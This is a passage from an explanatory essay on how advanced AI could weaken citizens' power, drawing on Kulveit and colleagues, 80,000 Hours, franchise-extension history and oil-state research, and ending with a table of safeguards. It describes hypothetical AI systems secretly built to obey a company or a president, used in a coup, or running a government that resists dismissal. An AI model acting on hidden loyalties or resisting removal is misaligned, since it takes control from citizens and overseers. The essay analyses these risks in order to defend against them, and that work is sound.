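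Citizens could try to protect themselves by taxing AI profits and sharing out the money, but this would make them more dependent on the state just as the state came to depend less on them. A worker can still earn a living if she loses her savings, but a pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing else. People living on state payments would be closer to the pensioner's position, and they would have to protect those payments by voting, without being able to threaten a strike.

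Each state would also worry about falling behind states that automated faster. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think people might see what was happening and still fail to stop it. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

### How a few people could take control

The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe can happen without anyone wanting power. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, focuses more on people who do want it. Until now, anyone with a very large plan has needed a great many helpers, and has had to persuade them that the plan was acceptable. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. Someone who commanded enough capable AI systems could carry out such a plan without most of those helpers, and so without their consent.

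One danger is a coup by whoever controls a country's military AI. This might be a head of state, if the armed forces had built systems to obey the person in office instead of the law. It might also be a company that had secretly designed the systems it sold to obey it, or an enemy that had hacked them. A second danger is that ministers might listen to an AI company more than to the electorate if it provided most of the government's tax revenue. And if most people relied on the same few companies' systems to explain the news, they might not notice that power was shifting, or might accept a biased account of why it should.

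80,000 Hours argues that even if most people opposed such a regime, "strikes and uprisings won't have any bite," because the regime would not need their labour and they could not threaten it by force. Dictators have always died eventually, but AI systems could go on enforcing a dead ruler's wishes.

80,000 Hours calls several of these routes speculative. It notes that democracies rarely slide all the way to dictatorship and that mature ones almost never have coups. That record is only partly reassuring, because past plotters needed the help of people who might refuse. A better reason for hope is that nearly everyone who is powerful today would lose if one small group took over, and has the means to prevent it.

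### Why rulers gave people the vote

If people's work and obedience help make their votes count, the same things should help explain how they got the vote. In nineteenth-century Europe, rich men with a monopoly on political power gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the rich did so mainly because they feared revolution.

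The puzzle is why the rich didn't just hand over some money and keep their power. Acemoglu and Robinson answer that the poor would not have believed the money would keep coming. In their model, the poor can revolt only in some years, and the rich stop paying as soon as the danger passes. Let y be what a poor person earns in a year, g what redistribution would add to it, q the chance that a revolt is possible in any given year, and β the weight she gives to next year compared with this one. At a moment when revolt threatens, a promise to redistribute is worth, as a yearly average,

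y + g × [1 − β(1 − q)].

The vote is worth y + g, because the poor are a majority and would redistribute every year. Suppose a poor citizen earns 10,000 euros (y), redistribution would add 5,000 (g), β is 0.95, and a revolution would leave her with 13,000 a year after the damage it does. If q is 0.1, the promise is worth 10,725 euros. She would rather revolt, so the rich have to give her the vote, which is worth 15,000. If q is 0.8, the promise is worth up to 14,050, and the rich can keep their power. The rich have to give her the vote if q is below about 0.58. This is a simplified form of the original model, to which Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) published a correction.

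In this model, rulers give money to people who can threaten them all the time, and the vote to people who can threaten them only occasionally. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may be why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state before it got full democracy. The model suggests that if AI is going to weaken ordinary people, they should turn the power they have now into lasting rights before they lose it.

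But the model can't show that such rights would last, because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote away once people have it. They reason that excluding people would be hard after they had formed parties. Kulveit and colleagues fear that it will become easier.

The history fits the model fairly well. Britain's prime minister, Earl Grey, said he was proposing the reform of 1832 "to prevent the necessity of revolution." Lord John Russell tried several times in the calmer 1850s to extend the vote further, but failed. After a recession and the Hyde Park riots of 1866, Parliament expanded the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Sweden's conservatives agreed to extend the vote in November 1918, when revolutions were under way in Russia and Germany and workers were protesting at home.

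A rival explanation is that politicians extended the vote to win the new voters' support. Acemoglu and Robinson object that the Conservatives, who passed the 1867 reform, lost the next election. The reform had also increased the electorate by 145 percent in the towns but only 45 percent in the counties, where the party was strongest. Another explanation is that the Enlightenment changed the rulers' values, but its ideas had spread across Europe long before Germany and Sweden became democracies. Acemoglu and Robinson do accept that British women got the vote mainly because values changed, since the suffragettes never seriously threatened a revolution. This is a large exception, because women are half the population.

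A vote in the House of Commons on 22 March 1831 allows a more exact test. The reform bill passed its second reading by 302 votes to 301. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, compared how members voted with the amount of violence and the number of petitions and peaceful meetings in their constituencies, and with whether the members themselves stood to gain or lose from the bill. Riots in towns had some effect on the votes, but riots in the countryside had none. Petitions and peaceful agitation mattered more than violence. Because the margin was a single vote, any of these influences could have settled the result.

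Aidt and Franck's earlier study, *Democratization under the threat of revolution* (2015), found a larger role for fear. They counted the Swing riots, a wave of unrest among farm workers in 1830 and 1831, within ten kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies. Constituencies with more riots nearby were more likely to elect a reformer in 1831. So rural riots seem to have frightened the members already in Parliament less than they frightened the few men who could vote.

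In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues report similar patterns in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa. For Africa, they used droughts, which governments don't cause, to separate the effect of riots from other causes of reform. According to Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015), drought raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points through its effect on riots. Droughts can also weaken a government in other ways, such as by emptying its treasury, so some of this effect may not be due to riots.

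Fear of revolt was therefore one cause among several. Peaceful campaigns don't depend on anyone's labour, so AI might leave them as effective as they were in 1831. But a peaceful crowd can also remind a government what an angry crowd could do, so it is hard to separate the effect of peaceful campaigning from the effect of fear of revolt.

Rulers needed soldiers as well. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied two centuries of taxes in twenty countries. They found that governments raised taxes on the rich most when they sent mass armies to war, and that extending the vote did much less by itself. They think this is because people who had to risk their lives could demand that the rich give up some wealth. This evidence is more about taxes than the vote, but in 1918 Britain did let men who had served in the war vote from the age of 19.

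With Massimiliano Onorato, they also found that railways made mass armies practical in the nineteenth century and that precise long-range weapons later made them less useful. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and its top income tax rate has fallen from 70 percent in 1980 to 37 percent, but Americans have kept the vote. When a state stops needing its citizens for one purpose, they may lose some of their gains but keep elections, at least while the state still needs them for others.

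### What happens in countries that live on oil

Some governments already need their citizens less than others do because they are funded by oil revenue. Political scientists call these *rentier states*, and Kulveit and colleagues use them to suggest what a government funded by AI profits might be like.

Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he accounted for differences such as income and religion. He suggested that oil money lets a government keep taxes low and spend freely, so people demand less of it, and that the money also pays for police to suppress those who still complain.

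Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that countries with and without much oil differ in many other ways. Saudi Arabia, for example, was already less democratic than Denmark before anyone found oil there. They followed each country over time, in some cases from the nineteenth century, to see whether it became less democratic as it relied more on oil, gas and minerals. They found no such effect, and some of their results suggested the opposite.

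Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014, using Haber and Menaldo's own data, that looking at the whole period hides a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil. After governments took over the industry, dictatorships with a lot of oil were less likely to become democracies. This fits the theory, because oil can free a government from depending on taxpayers only if the government gets the money. But a change that researchers look for after seeing the earlier results is weaker evidence than one they predicted.

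Even if Ross is right, he has mainly shown that oil helps dictators avoid democracy. Citizens of a democracy would need to know whether oil helps a government abolish elections. Norway was already a rich democracy when it found its large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. Venezuela lost free elections, but only after decades as an oil-rich democracy and for reasons well beyond oil. Comparing AI to oil may also understate the danger from AI, because even an oil state needs human soldiers and clerks.

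### How much governments still need people

Governments are still far from being able to do without their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received about 60 percent of American national income for over a century. Individual income tax and payroll taxes supply more than four fifths of US federal revenue, and corporation tax supplies only about a tenth. A government funded mainly by AI profits would have to reverse those proportions.

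There are early signs that AI is affecting young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an August 2025 paper by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, reported a 13 percent relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. Their August 2026 update put employment in this group 19 percent below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement of workers. A gap like this matters a great deal to people looking for a first job, but it hardly affects how much tax a state collects or whether a general strike would hurt the state.

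Forecasts of when AI could replace all human workers vary widely. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but a 50 percent chance that it would automate all human occupations only by 2116. The two questions are so similar that the 69-year gap suggests neither date is reliable.

Employment figures also might not show the change that matters most, because a state could automate its police, army and tax office while most people still had jobs in shops, hospitals and schools. Citizens could still hurt the government by striking, but far fewer of them would have jobs in which they could refuse an order to ignore an election. To detect this change early, researchers would have to count the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a government needs, as well as the workers it taxes.

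### Whether everyone would lose power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, accepts that a state has less reason to serve its citizens when it no longer needs their work, but denies that everyone would lose power if AI were *aligned*, meaning it reliably did what the people in charge of it wanted. Wages might vanish, but the income would then go to the humans who owned the machines. Presidents and heads of AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control, and only a few dozen people would have to agree on how to prevent it.

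According to the notes, power would therefore concentrate in a small group. All humans losing power despite aligned AI is perhaps a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, though the notes present this figure as a guess.

One participant in the online discussion replied that people with formal power don't always keep real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has no say in how much they collect or what they spend it on. Another participant objected that British kings lost their power through open conflict, not through a gradual change that nobody noticed. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II fled the country. If presidents fought as hard as those kings did, the shift of power to AI might not be so gradual.

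The dispute matters a great deal for humanity but much less for the bus passenger. The notes and the paper agree on what affects her most. If she owns no shares in an AI company and has no friends in government, she loses her part in controlling the country whether power goes to a few executives or to nobody.

The notes also say that a gradual change would leave time to respond, with help from capable AI, so it may be better to wait until the problem is clearer. Waiting works only if people can still respond by then. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop learning skills that AI is about to take over. After fifteen years, perhaps nobody would remember how to plan a bus network without the system, and voters who wanted to get rid of it would have to accept a year of chaos on the roads.

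Another objection is that citizens don't have this kind of power now. A commenter on a later post about gradual disempowerment observed that even a large majority can't reliably get a particular data centre switched off, let alone quickly, because courts protect the company's property rights. Someone else replied that a big enough majority that cared enough could elect legislators to pass a law.

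Both seem right, since a majority has some power over one building, but that power is slow and uncertain. An AI government would run in buildings like that one, so the objection matters mainly because such a government could be hard to remove. A vote to dismiss the system might lead to years of lawsuits over who owns the computers, and the system could stay in charge throughout. A country could avoid this by settling in advance who owns the computers and who has the authority to shut them down.

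### What would keep an AI government removable

Most of the safeguards in the table come from Kulveit and colleagues or 80,000 Hours, who designed them for the wider dangers of AI. But each could help citizens enforce a vote to dismiss an AI government.

| Safeguard | How it could help | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| People must approve critical decisions | Someone can still refuse an order | Approvers with the time and skill to disagree |
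| AI systems obey the law above any person | A leader can't use them to stay in office | Training that works, and independent courts |
| Outside experts inspect the systems | They may find hidden loyalties | Full access, and tools as good as the developer's |
| Several groups have access to the best AI | No one group can overpower the rest | Owners willing to share, and systems that are safe to share |
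| Staff can report abuses without punishment | Citizens hear of a plot early | Human staff who are there to see it |
| The state taxes AI income and pays citizens | People can afford to organise | A government that keeps paying |

Training AI systems to obey the law could do the most good. If the fifteen AI commanders in the earlier example always refused unlawful orders, the president's chance of annulling the election would fall to zero, which is lower than with twenty human commanders. So automation could make elections either safer or less safe. But the systems would need to know what was lawful, and a president who had packed the courts could get a judge to rule the election void.

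Safeguards can also undermine one another. 80,000 Hours warns that giving the government more power over AI companies would make it harder for a company to seize control but easier for officials to do so. Requiring people to approve every important decision is expensive and slow, so ministries would be tempted to approve decisions without reviewing them. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, both for this reason and because countries that accept them may fall behind those that don't.

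To dismiss an AI government, citizens would also need people who could take over its work. A country could keep a reserve of officials who know how to set fares and pay pensions, then switch the system off for a week each year and let them run the ministries. If the buses stopped that week, voters would learn that they could no longer safely dismiss the system, while there was still time to train more people.
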